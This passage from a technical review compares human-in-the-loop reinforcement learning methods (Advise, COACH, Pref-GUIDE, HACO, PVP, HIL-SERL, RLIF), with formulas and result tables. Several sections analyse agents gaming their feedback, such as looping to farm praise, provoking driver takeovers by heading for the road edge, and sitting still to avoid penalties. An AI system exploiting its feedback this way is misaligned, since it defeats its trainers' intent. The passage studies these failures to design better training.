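Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the learner's own, which come from Bayesian Q-learning. This method keeps a distribution over each Q-value, so it can estimate how likely each action is to be the best. Suppose it gives action A a probability of 0.3 and action B 0.7, and the person has twice called A right. Griffith and colleagues assume that only one action per state is optimal, so the labels give A a probability of 0.94 and B 0.06. The products are 0.28 and 0.04, and after rescaling them to sum to 1, the agent takes A about 87% of the time. Advise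 does not use the labels to update its Q-values. It also needs no schedule for fading the labels out, because once experience has made the learner nearly certain of B, its estimate will outweigh two labels.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of Knox and Stone's methods on a 5-by-5 Pac-Man board and a 4-by-4 version of Frogger. The teacher was a program that knew the best move in each state. It gave feedback with probability L, and the feedback was correct with probability C. The scores below are total reward over 300 games, averaged over 500 runs and scaled so that 0 is the score of the learner without feedback and 1 is the maximum. Each cell gives the Pac-Man score first and the Frogger score second.

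| Method | Constant and correct (L = 1, C = 1) | Infrequent (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Inconsistent (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.16 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.03 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.18 / 0.01 |

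Advise has the best score in six of the eight columns of results, and it never falls meaningfully below the learner without feedback. The results also complicate Knox and Stone's conclusion. Action biasing beats reward shaping in every column, though often by less than the spread between runs, while control sharing, one of the two winners in 2012, does worse than reward shaping in every column. Control sharing acts on the choice of action as directly as possible, so when it follows bad advice, that advice determines the whole decision. This was disastrous in Pac-Man when only 55% of the labels were right. Acting directly on the choice of action therefore seems to help only if the agent also gives the advice a sensible weight.

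Advise did better partly because it was given the true value of C, the teacher's consistency, whereas the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. At C = 0.55, two surplus "right" labels raise the probability to only 0.60, so they have little effect on Advise. Griffith and colleagues tried retuning action biasing and found that the best number of points per label depended on the teacher's consistency. For inconsistent feedback in Pac-Man, the best value they tried was zero, which means the labels had no effect.

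Advise also worked when the estimate of C was wrong. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, while an estimate of 1 sped up learning in these two games. Griffith and colleagues warn, however, that overconfidence can lead to a worse policy elsewhere. On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 labelled states, Advise still helped, but the other three methods made almost no difference with their old settings.

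The formula treats every label as independent evidence, and the simulated teacher's errors were independent. But a person who misjudges a situation once will probably misjudge it again. With C = 0.8, ten repetitions of the same mistake would lead Advise to calculate a probability above 99.999% that the wrong action is correct. Counting labels also requires the agent to return to the same state, which a robot with cameras almost never does.

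In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg and colleagues (2015) tested Advise with 26 people, setting C to 0.7. The participants judged recorded Pac-Man games, and a learner then used their labels over 1,000 games. On one board the average score was 426 with no teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with people. On a second board the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher labelled every departure from one winning strategy as wrong, whereas people accepted other good moves. Takeovers carry the same risk, because a person may override a good move merely because they have a different plan.

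### COACH: approval relative to current behaviour

TAMER and Advise both assume that a person judges an action by its quality alone, whatever the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden cells. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). In the first two episodes, some participants saw their dog walk through the forbidden cells, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and some saw it take the best route. In the third and last episode, every dog took the same roundabout route.

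People gave the first step of the last episode an average of 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had behaved the same way throughout, and −10.8 if it had been good. So the same action got mild praise when it was an improvement and criticism when it wasn't.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles an advantage, defined as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of carrying on with the current policy from state s. Imagine three actions worth 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent has learned the best one, the middle action's advantage is −1. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers work this way deliberately, rewarding a halfway improvement and later withdrawing the reward.

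The data support the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of about zero, yet people criticised it at least as much as they criticised the dog that had got worse. They seem to have judged the dog partly against the ideal route in the instructions.

If feedback is an advantage, it can go straight into the policy's update. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the others, and they normally need a critic to estimate the advantage. COACH, for "convergent actor-critic by humans", puts the person's feedback f in the critic's place:

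Δθ = α f ∇θ π(s, a) / π(s, a)

π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, θ stands for the policy's weights, and α is the step size. The gradient gives the change in weights that would make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent taking some actions more often than others. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The update needs one number for the action the agent took and does not need the slope of Q.

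To reach the steps before the judged moment, COACH uses an eligibility trace, a running sum of recent gradients in which older ones count for less:

e ← λe + ∇θ π(s, a) / π(s, a), then θ ← θ + α f e

The real-time version also shifts the feedback a few steps earlier, because people take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. The trace assigns credit to earlier actions, as TD learning does in a critic-mediated method, but more crudely, because it gives credit according to how recent an action was, whether or not that action contributed to the result.

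### The case against treating approval as reward

An agent that maximises the sum of its praise can sometimes collect more by never finishing the task. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this in a simulated 8-by-5 grid, where the agent has to get around a row of bad cells to reach the goal. One feedback scheme gave +1 for each correct move and +5 for reaching the goal. The safe route takes nine moves, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the feedback along it is worth about 12. An agent that steps forward for +1, steps back for 0 and repeats this forever collects about 50. Q-learning, a standard critic-based method, failed under this scheme. Griffith and colleagues had found similar loops when they used reward shaping in Frogger.

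This argument depends on the task having an end. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that if the task never ends, and correct actions earn 1 and others 0, the trainer's intended policy maximises the total reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, that policy would be worth 100, twice as much as the loop. So Q-learning can use approval as a reward in a task that goes on indefinitely, such as keeping a pole balanced, but may learn to stall in one that stops at a goal.

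The other two schemes in the grid show how much each algorithm depends on the kind of feedback it was designed for. With ordinary task rewards, Q-learning did well and TAMER could fail to learn. COACH did poorly without a trace, but with λ = 0.9 it did reasonably well, though it learned more slowly than Q-learning. When the feedback was the exact advantage of the current policy, COACH did best. TAMER failed to improve in 29% of its runs, and Q-learning was still doing badly after 100 episodes in 14% of its runs. Under the +1 scheme, TAMER was slightly ahead of COACH. All the feedback came from a simulated trainer, so the comparison doesn't show which scheme people follow.

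MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of the researchers gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 through a game controller. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. In the back-and-forth task, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the other task, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach. MacGlashan and colleagues attributed that failure to TAMER's inability to reinforce a long history of actions.

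In one test, many rapid presses of the praise button had taught the TAMER robot to stay still near the ball, but a single further press made it drive off. That press was weaker praise than TAMER had learned to predict for staying, so it lowered the prediction until moving forward scored higher. COACH avoids this because any positive feedback makes the action more likely. Its traces also let it learn from the single reward at the cylinder. The weight of a past action halved in less than half a second for feedback of +1 or −1, but took almost four minutes to halve for +4, so the reward at the cylinder could reinforce practically the whole session. These are demonstrations by an expert trainer who knew the algorithm, with no counts of repeated trials.

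Shah and colleagues later found that COACH ignores the discount factor when it weights its updates, so it can settle on a policy that gives too much weight to distant rewards. In a five-state example, going left leads to a total reward of about 14 and going right to about 10, but the left-hand reward arrives later, so right is the better choice for any discount factor below about 0.6. COACH behaves as though the factor were 1 and goes left. Their variant multiplies each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They prove that it converges under reward, right-or-wrong and advantage feedback, although the original already converged when the feedback was a true advantage.

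COACH was a strong argument for training the policy directly, but MacGlashan and colleagues didn't compare it with existing direct methods. *TAMER+RL*'s action biasing combines approval with a task reward, while COACH uses approval alone. The 2021 survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* still described the comparison between COACH and TAMER+RL as unclear.

### Pref-GUIDE: from live scores back to a reward model

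When feedback updates the policy directly, the updates stop when the person stops giving feedback. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, argue for the indirect route by asking what an agent should learn from after its trainer leaves. They build on GUIDE, a system in which a person watches an agent and continuously moves a score between −1 and 1. While the person is there, GUIDE adds the score to a sparse task reward. Afterwards, a regression model predicts the score the person would have given, and the agent trains on the predictions.

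Ji and Chen found that people's scores drift, with nearly identical behaviour getting very different scores at different times. They attribute this to rising expectations, with people praising exploration early on and criticising it later. This fits MacGlashan and colleagues' finding. COACH makes use of the drift, but Pref-GUIDE tries to cancel it by assuming that a person's standard barely changes within five seconds and comparing only scores from the same five-second window. Each window holds 10 short clips, which gives 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns to predict which clip in each pair the person preferred.

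A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, pools judgments from many people. Each person's reward model votes on every pair, and the share of votes becomes the label, with a tie counting as half a vote for each clip. If 35 of 50 models favour clip A, 10 favour clip B and 5 score them equally, the label is 0.75 in favour of A. A final reward model learns from these labels.

The tests used recorded feedback from 50 people on three visual tasks: bowling, finding a treasure, and hide-and-seek. Each person had guided an agent for 5 minutes in bowling and 10 in the others. The agents then trained without people for another 15 or 50 minutes, and the results were averaged over five random seeds. With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the single-person version beat GUIDE on all three tasks. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE on finding the treasure.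 Voting did best on every task with either group, and on the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks it beat a reward experts designed by hand. Removing either the short windows or the ties lowered performance.

Preferences reach the policy indirectly here. The score becomes a set of pairs, which train a reward model. The reward model then trains a critic, and the policy follows the critic's gradient, because the learner is the algorithm that Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2015. The method still works very well, which is decent evidence that human judgment can train a policy indirectly, at least when there is plenty of it. The reward model also keeps scoring new behaviour for up to 50 minutes after the last human input, which COACH's update cannot do.

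However, the pairs are weaker than those from takeovers because the two clips usually begin in different states. Ji and Chen also compared Pref-GUIDE only with methods that train on rewards, not with training a policy directly on the same pairs. Their results therefore favour comparisons over raw scores, but don't show that training a reward model is the best way to use the comparisons.

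## HACO and PVP: learning values from driver takeovers

Pref-GUIDE turns a trainer's scores into a reward model, which trains a critic. HACO, from 2022, and PVP, from 2023, leave out the reward model and train the critic directly on the person's preferences. Bolei Zhou's research group developed both, mostly in MetaDrive, a simulator where the agent has to drive a car to a destination through traffic and obstacles. The agent controls the car with two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking. It trains on 50 road scenes, and its success rate is the share of drives it completes without help on 50 other scenes. During training, a person watches every drive and takes over when the car is about to do something dangerous or is getting nowhere. The simulator also computes a reward, but neither method uses it.

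### HACO: pushing two scores apart

At every step of a takeover, HACO's critic has two actions to compare, the corrective action a⁺ and the rejected action a⁻. Li and colleagues add the difference between their scores to the critic's loss:

Q(s, a⁻) − Q(s, a⁺)

Making this smaller raises the score of the person's action and lowers the score of the agent's. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains on fixed datasets and guards against inflated scores for actions the data don't cover.

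The person drives only about a quarter of the steps, so TD learning has to supply the scores for the rest. It uses the executed action, whoever chose it, and the target

y = γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

where a′ is an action sampled from the policy and the term with α is soft actor-critic's entropy bonus. The usual reward is missing. Leaving the bonus aside, a critic that scored every action 0 would fit these targets perfectly, so all the differences between its scores go back to takeovers. With a discount factor of 0.99, they shrink to 37% of their size a hundred steps earlier.

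To see what the critic had learned, Li and colleagues placed the car by hand at different points on the map and plotted the critic's scores. The scores were very low around a merging vehicle and low in a lane full of traffic cones. They were higher to the right of another vehicle than to its left, which matched the driver's habit of passing on the right. These are only four chosen scenes, but they suggest that scattered takeovers can give the critic a usable estimate of which positions are good or bad.

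### Agents that provoke takeovers

With these terms alone, HACO's agent drove straight for the edge of the road, and its success rate fell from 0.83 to 0. Li and colleagues explain that the critic scores the combined driving of agent and person rather than the agent's driving alone. Near the edge, the person takes over and performs high-scoring actions, so the critic learns to score heading for the edge highly too. In a test drive nobody takes over, so the car leaves the road.

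The loss function helps explain this failure. For the corrective action, the critic minimises (Q − y)² − Q, which is smallest at Q = y + ½. A reward of ½ on that step would give the same minimum. So although HACO has no explicit reward, its loss in effect adds a reward of ½ to every step that the person drives and nothing to the steps that the agent drives alone. If the takeover lasts long enough and the policy would continue as the person does, the score settles at 50, the solution of Q = 0.99Q + ½. Lowering the score of the rejected action counteracts this, but evidently not enough.

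Li and colleagues' remedy is a second critic, Q_int, which estimates the future cost of takeovers. The cost of one takeover is

C = 1 − (a⁻ · a⁺) / (‖a⁻‖ ‖a⁺‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two actions, which measures how closely their directions match. Suppose the agent steers right at 0.6 and accelerates at 0.8. If the person steers left at 0.6 and accelerates just as hard, the cost is 0.72. If the person keeps the steering but brakes at 0.8, the cost is 1.28, and if the person reverses both, it is 2. But the cost doesn't depend on the size of the actions. If both are going straight and the agent brakes at 0.1 while the person brakes at 1, the cost is 0, even though the difference might determine whether the car crashes.

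HACO charges the cost at the first step of each takeover only, and TD learning passes it back to earlier steps. The policy then maximises

Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) − Q_int(s, a)

so a takeover can raise the first critic's score but always counts against the agent in the second.

When Li and colleagues replaced the cosine cost with a flat cost of 1 for every takeover, the agent learned to stay at its starting point, and success was again 0. They attribute this to late reactions. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be doing the right thing, and a flat cost penalizes it anyway. The cosine cost is close to zero when the agent's action agrees with the person's.

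They also asked the driver to take over less often but for longer, which cut the success rate to 0.397. They think this makes the cost signal too sparse. The hidden reward of ½ may also contribute, since a 20-step takeover could raise the first critic's score by up to about 9 but adds a cost of at most 2 in the second. Each of these results comes from a single run. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) describes an extension of HACO that also penalises the car for disturbing the traffic behind it, and reports a success rate of 0.02 both with a flat takeover cost and with none.

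The full version of HACO reached a success rate of 0.83 in three runs of 30,000 steps, each taking about 50 minutes. The person drove about 8,300 of those steps. Soft actor-critic, given the simulator's reward and a penalty for crashes, needed a million steps to reach 0.82. It had about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with HACO's 30.

The difference in violations mainly reflects the person's vigilance. Peng and colleagues prove a bound on how often unwanted actions happen during shared driving. The discounted number is at most

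(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

where κ is the chance per step that the person lets an unwanted action pass, ε is the chance that the person's own action is unwanted, and ψ is the intervention rate. With κ = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and ψ = 0.37, this comes to 0.47. The bound doesn't cover the agent's driving after the person leaves. An agent that provoked a takeover at every step would still have a low bound, of 1.1.

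Li and colleagues also trained HACO in one town of CARLA, another driving simulator, and tested it in a second town. HACO completed 35% of its drives after 8,000 training steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had the same completion rate after 500,000 steps.

HACO's cars drove timidly and often gave way at intersections. Li and colleagues attribute this to the takeovers, in which people typically slow the car down. The critic may have learned these corrections accurately, but the corrections showed how to get out of dangerous situations, not how to drive in normal conditions.

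### PVP: scores with a ceiling

Before settling on PVP's labels, Peng and colleagues tried a simpler method, giving a reward of +1 for every step the person drives. The policy learned nothing, however much the person intervened. The agent could collect the reward only while somebody was correcting it, so it constantly misbehaved. At a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent takeover is worth 100, while flawless driving without help is worth 0. A reward of −1 for the rejected action would balance this, but the rejected action never runs, so it has no Bellman target.

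PVP's labels of +1 and −1 don't need a next state, because the critic fits them directly as if they were known scores. They also limit how much a takeover can be worth. Multiplying out the squared errors on the two labels gives

(Q(s, a⁺) − 1)² + (Q(s, a⁻) + 1)² = 2 [Q(s, a⁻) − Q(s, a⁺)] + Q(s, a⁺)² + Q(s, a⁻)² + 2

The part in square brackets is HACO's loss. PVP adds the two squared scores, which penalise large values of either sign. HACO pushes the two scores apart with the same force whether the gap is 1 or 1,000. In PVP the push weakens as each score approaches its label and stops when it gets there. The difference is greatest for the rejected action. That action has no Bellman target, so nothing in HACO's loss keeps its score from falling indefinitely.

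The ceiling also leaves the agent with little to gain from provoking takeovers. The long takeover that leads to a score of 50 in HACO settles at 0.99 in PVP, where the critic averages the label with the Bellman target. Good driving without help can score nearly as much once TD learning has passed values back to it. This weaker incentive to provoke takeovers may be why PVP works without a second critic, though Peng and colleagues don't test it.

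PVP keeps the reward-free TD term but balances each batch between the person's steps and the agent's, whereas HACO samples uniformly from a single replay buffer. PVP also replaces HACO's stochastic policy with a deterministic one, based on the actor-critic algorithm TD3, because people found the random jitter exhausting to supervise.

The labels also work with DQN, a method that picks the highest-scoring action from a list and has no separate policy network. With the labels, a DQN agent learned to find its way through a door to a goal in a small grid world, which ordinary DQN failed to do. This was the only task in which the person could see the agent's proposed action before deciding whether to override it, because there was no time for that in the driving tasks.

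### Testing PVP's parts

Peng and colleagues tested PVP most fully on MetaDrive, with a keyboard, and on CARLA, with a steering wheel. The MetaDrive agent received a list of sensor readings, while the CARLA agent learned from overhead images of the road. The runs lasted about 40,000 steps on MetaDrive and 24,000 on CARLA. The table gives the share of test drives completed. A dash means they report no such test.

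| Version | MetaDrive | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.857 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| Without TD learning | 0.220 | – |
| With the simulator's reward | 0.755 | 0.467 |
| With CQL's unbounded loss, as in HACO | – | 0.266 |
| Without balanced buffers | – | 0.33 |
| Without the agent's own driving data | – | 0.33 |
| With a random policy | – | 0.20 |
| HACO | 0.139 | 0.40 |

Only the rows with a ± come from repeated runs. Every other figure comes from one run with one person and is the score of the best version of the network saved during that run. The single-run CARLA scores are all multiples of 1/15, which is consistent with 15 test drives each. If so, the 0.467 and 0.266 in the table represent seven and four completed drives.

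The versions also learned from different amounts of human driving, because people intervene as often as they think necessary. On CARLA, the person drove 6,600 steps for PVP, 2,800 for the version without balanced buffers and 12,300 for the version with a random policy. Unbalanced buffers may well have hurt performance, as Peng and colleagues believe, but the agent trained with them also had less than half as much human data as PVP.

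The drop without TD learning is large enough to trust that TD learning helps. The agent trained without it still collected about 70% of PVP's total reward, so it seems to have driven fairly far before failing. On CARLA, the version without the agent's own data could apply TD learning only to steps that the person drove, and it completed 33% of its drives. Both results fit the idea that PVP works by passing values from takeovers back through ordinary driving.

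Methods that only copy the corrections can't do this. On MetaDrive, HG-DAgger succeeded in 4.5% of drives, and Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which copies corrections but gives them extra weight, succeeded in 46.5%. On CARLA, however, IWR reached 60%, beating HACO and every altered version of PVP, so putting the preference in the critic helped there only with PVP's full design.

Although the simulator's reward lowered success, it reduced crashes on MetaDrive, where a collision loses 5 points. The agent with the reward crashed 30 times during training, compared with about 77 for PVP. It also crashed slightly less often in test drives.

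Scale may be another cause, besides the suspected mismatch with human preferences. A good drive on MetaDrive earns around 350 points, so a critic trained on the reward can output scores in the tens. If the Bellman target for the person's action is 30, averaging it with a label of +1 gives 15.5, so a label meant to mark the action as good nearly halves its score.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, also argue that mixing proxy values with rewards can destabilise training, so they give the reward its own critic. Their car first learns from takeovers with a variant of PVP. A copy of its policy then trains on the reward alone, and the car follows the copy only in states where the reward critic predicts with enough confidence that the copy will do better. Success rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and crashes per drive fell by about half. This took another 950,000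 training steps, which may account for some of the gain. Still, the improvement suggests that Peng and colleagues' result applies to putting the reward in the same critic as the labels, and that a reward can still help in a separate critic.

The best evidence for bounded scores comes from replacing PVP's loss with CQL's while keeping the rest of PVP unchanged. On CARLA, success fell to 0.266, even though the person drove more steps than with PVP. Peng and colleagues' plots of the scores during training show that they grew much larger with CQL's loss, and that the scores of executed and proposed actions became hard to tell apart, while a clear margin remained with PVP's labels.

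The random policy did worst on CARLA, apparently because people couldn't respond in time when the car suddenly swerved. But HACO scored even lower, at 0.20, with a deterministic policy, so randomness doesn't explain its low score. Peng and colleagues also recruited five students to train agents with several methods and rate the experience. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 meant the least stress, PVP averaged 4.7 and HACO 2.3.

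### Why HACO scored 0.83 in one paper and 0.139 in another

HACO's 0.139 on MetaDrive is far below the 0.83 in its own paper. All three of HACO's authors are among PVP's five, so the rerun wasn't done by a rival group. They used a keyboard instead of the original steering wheel, and Peng and colleagues show that the device matters a lot for HACO. On a gamepad, people tend to push the stick to its limit. HACO's loss keeps raising the scores of these extreme actions, and the policy quickly learns to imitate them. HACO never completed a test drive after training with a gamepad, while PVP had its best result with one.

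But the device can't account for the whole difference. With a steering wheel, the rerun still reached only 0.355, despite 10,000 more training steps than the original. The rerun also used batches of 128 steps instead of 1,024, a learning rate three times as high, a different value for the main setting of the CQL loss, and a different software library. The drivers may have differed too. Nobody has tested these changes one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

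Later studies don't settle whether HACO's results replicate. *HAIM-DRL* reports a success rate of 0.83 for HACO, in line with the original result, from three runs with one experienced driver at a steering wheel. However, some of its figures may not be new measurements, because the results for another baseline match those in HACO's paper to the last digit, and the success rate with rarer takeovers is 0.397 in both papers. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, found a success rate of only 0.11 for HACO, but they stopped training after 10,000 steps.

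| Study | Device | Training steps | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Wheel | 30,000 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | – |
| *HAIM-DRL* | Wheel | 30,000 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | – |
| Peng and colleagues | Wheel | 40,000 | 0.355 | 0.808 |
| Peng and colleagues | Keyboard | 40,000 | 0.139 | 0.857 ± 0.04 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gamepad | 40,000 | 0.0 | 0.920 |
| Cai and colleagues | Gamepad | 10,000 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.46 ± 0.08 |
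| Li, Wang and colleagues | Wheel | 50,000 | – | 0.81 ± 0.04 |

PVP's results vary much less than HACO's. It succeeded in more than 80% of drives with all three devices, and Li, Wang and colleagues, who work at other universities, got a success rate of 0.81 in three runs of their own. But the two methods' best results are nearly equal, so the gap between 0.139 and 0.857 is much larger than the improvement PVP's changes make to a well-tuned HACO.

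HACO and PVP both put the preference in the critic, so these runs do not compare training the critic with training the policy. They show that training through the critic can produce good driving, and that success can depend heavily on how the preference enters the critic. A poor result for one such method is therefore weak evidence against the whole approach.

### PVP on mobile robots

In 2025, Zhou's group took PVP out of the simulator. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with a version called PVP4Real. It keeps the labels, the reward-free TD term and the balanced buffers, but adds an imitation loss to the policy:

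−Q(s, π(s)) − log π(a⁺ | s)

The policy minimises this sum. The first term makes it follow the critic as before, and the second, which applies only at takeover steps, makes the person's action more likely regardless of the critic's score. Peng, Liu and Zhou write that the original PVP did not explicitly push the policy towards human behaviour and that this made it less efficient. The PVP group had therefore already moved part of the correction into the policy's loss a year before Mo and colleagues criticised HACO and PVP for working mainly through the critic. But the imitation loss uses only the corrective action, so the comparison with the rejected action still affects the policy only through the critic.

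The delivery robot learned to travel along a corridor about 20 metres long without hitting obstacles or people, using only colour and depth images. Both robots learned to follow a person at a distance of about 4 metres, using the position and size of a box that a detection program drew around the person. Each training session consisted of 2,000 steps, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. The robots had no pretraining for these tasks and no reward.

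Peng, Liu and Zhou compared PVP4Real with policies trained by behavioural cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving, running 20 trials of each sub-task. In the corridor, PVP4Real passed fixed obstacles in 85% of trials and moving people in 90%, compared with 50% and 45% for cloning. It made every emergency stop, compared with 60% for cloning. With PVP4Real, the legged robot followed people in every trial, including those in which the person set off sideways in a sharp turn, which nobody had demonstrated in training, whereas the cloned policy lost the person every time.

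These are strong results for so little training, but cloning is a weak baseline. Both tasks also need only two numbers per action, a forward speed and a turning speed. On Mo and colleagues' robot arm, which moves in six dimensions, a modified PVP pressed the bell in every trial but succeeded in only about a third of trials on two harder tasks. HACO's success rate was never above 6%.

Peng, Liu and Zhou didn't run the original PVP on the robots, so the robot trials can't show what the imitation loss adds. They did compare PVP4Real with PVP in MetaDrive, with eight runs per method and a trained driving program in place of the person, and PVP4Real needed fewer takeovers. But the program took over whenever the agent chose an action that the program would have been unlikely to choose, and the imitation loss trains the agent to choose the program's actions. That almost guarantees fewer takeovers,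 whether or not the agent drives better.

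## HIL-SERL and PACT: replaying corrections and repairing the critic

HACO and PVP train the critic on preference pairs and ignore the task reward. HIL-SERL, a common baseline in later work on robot arms, learns from the task reward instead. It stores each correction as ordinary experience and never uses the rejected action. PACT argues that the reward alone gives credit to the wrong actions, so it adds the preference pair to HIL-SERL.

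### HIL-SERL: corrections as ordinary experience

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) prepare each task in two steps. An operator first steers the arm for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These are used to train a classifier that judges success from camera images, and its output becomes the reward, 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the arm practises on its own, and the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. (Jianlan Luo, the first author, also led the work on RLIF below, but ReF-HIL comes from a different Luo.)

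The system keeps two replay buffers. One holds the demonstrations and every step the person controls during training. The other holds all training steps, whether the person or the agent is in control. Each batch takes half its steps from each buffer. If the first buffer holds 3,000 steps and the second 20,000, a corrective step is sampled nearly eight times as often as one of the agent's own steps.

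A correction gets no other special treatment. The critic learns from ordinary Bellman targets and the policy follows the critic's gradient, as in soft actor-critic. A correction earns a high score only if it leads to success. If the person takes a detour that adds ten steps, a discount factor of 0.98 leaves the correction with 82% of the score of a direct route. The critic can therefore give a clumsy correction a lower score, which is useful because Teegavarapu and colleagues found many clumsy ones. But the training data no longer record that the person disapproved of what the agent was about to do.

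The gripper has a separate critic that scores "open", "close" and "stay", and the system picks the action with the highest score. Because only the order of these scores matters, the arm's slope problem doesn't affect the gripper.

### Perfect scores, given enough time

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each of 12 tasks, which included plugging memory into a motherboard, using two robot arms to install a car dashboard and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, which took 6. The imitation baselines had an average success rate of 49.7%. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the baselines, because discounting makes its critic assign higher values to quicker solutions, an incentive that imitation lacks.

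For ten of the tasks, the baseline was HG-DAgger, which averaged about 54% with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. The other two tasks were whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan. Corrections are impractical for such fast movements, so the baseline there was plain behavioural cloning.

Luo and colleagues also replaced the corrections with 200 demonstrations on three tasks. Success fell to 48% on the memory task and 0% on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% on the flipping task. Corrections seem to matter most where the arm has to keep adjusting to visual feedback.

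The same experiments include a rough comparison of the two routes, though with demonstrations instead of takeovers. DAPG adds a term to the policy's loss that pulls the policy towards the demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, it reached 8% on the memory task, 18% on the dashboard and 72% on flipping. Comparing these figures with HIL-SERL's 100% would be unfair, because DAPG had no corrections. Compared with HIL-SERL without corrections, DAPG did better on the dashboard and worse on the other two tasks. The underlying algorithms also differ, so this is weak evidence about which route is better.

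On the memory task, Luo and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.2 to each action and recorded how much the critic's score varied. The variation grew during training in the states the arm visited most. The critic had therefore learned to distinguish between actions close to the policy's own, which the policy's update requires. The measurement doesn't show whether the critic's slope pointed toward better actions.

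Other groups have had much less success with HIL-SERL when training time was short. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) report that it reached 100% success at picking up and inserting a USB plug, but only after about five hours, while their own method reached 99% in 30 minutes. In the ReF-HIL experiments of Luo and colleagues, the best method needed 18 to 63 minutes of active training to reach 90%, while HIL-SERL ended between 0% and 16.7% on all five tasks. It also failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps that Teegavarapu and colleagues allowed in their trials with four people. HIL-SERL can reach perfect scores, but only with enough training time, and most of the later methods were designed to shorten that time.

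### RLIF: the takeover as a penalty

A takeover can also replace the task reward. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the agent's last step before an intervention and 0 to every other step. The person then has to notice mistakes but doesn't have to fix them well. In one simulation, a two-legged walker learned from an expert that scored only about 20, on a scale where a good reference policy scores 100. RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger scored 12. RLIF scored only 19 when the expert stepped in at random moments, so most of the useful information was in the timing of the interventions. With a human operator, a robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with 100% success. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

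The simulated expert, however, reacted to single actions, usually intervening when its own action scored higher than the agent's by some margin. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real people instead took over after stretches in which progress had stalled or reversed. By their reference critic's estimates, the agent's actions at the moment of takeover were about as close to the best available as its actions at other times. RLIF, like HIL-SERL, failed to learn within the budget of the study's user trials. RLIF's penalty also resembles the flat takeover penalty that left HACO's car sitting at its starting point. An arm that stands still avoids the −1 unless the operator also intervenes when it is idle.

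### Undeserved credit before a takeover

If people step in after progress has stalled, the steps just before a takeover are likely to be among the worst in the episode. HIL-SERL doesn't mark these steps. Liu and colleagues argue that this is a problem whenever the person rescues the episode, because the reward for success then propagates back to the mistakes that made the rescue necessary.

Suppose the person takes over and finishes the task in 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.98, the value PACT uses, the first corrective step is worth 0.68. If credit passes back freely to the steps before the takeover, the agent's last step is worth 0.67 and a step ten earlier is worth 0.55, so the blunder scores almost as well as the correction. HIL-SERL notes a similar problem and advises operators not to keep giving long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the critic's scores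 and can destabilise training, particularly early on. Yet it also reports that its own team gave long interventions while the policy was still immature.

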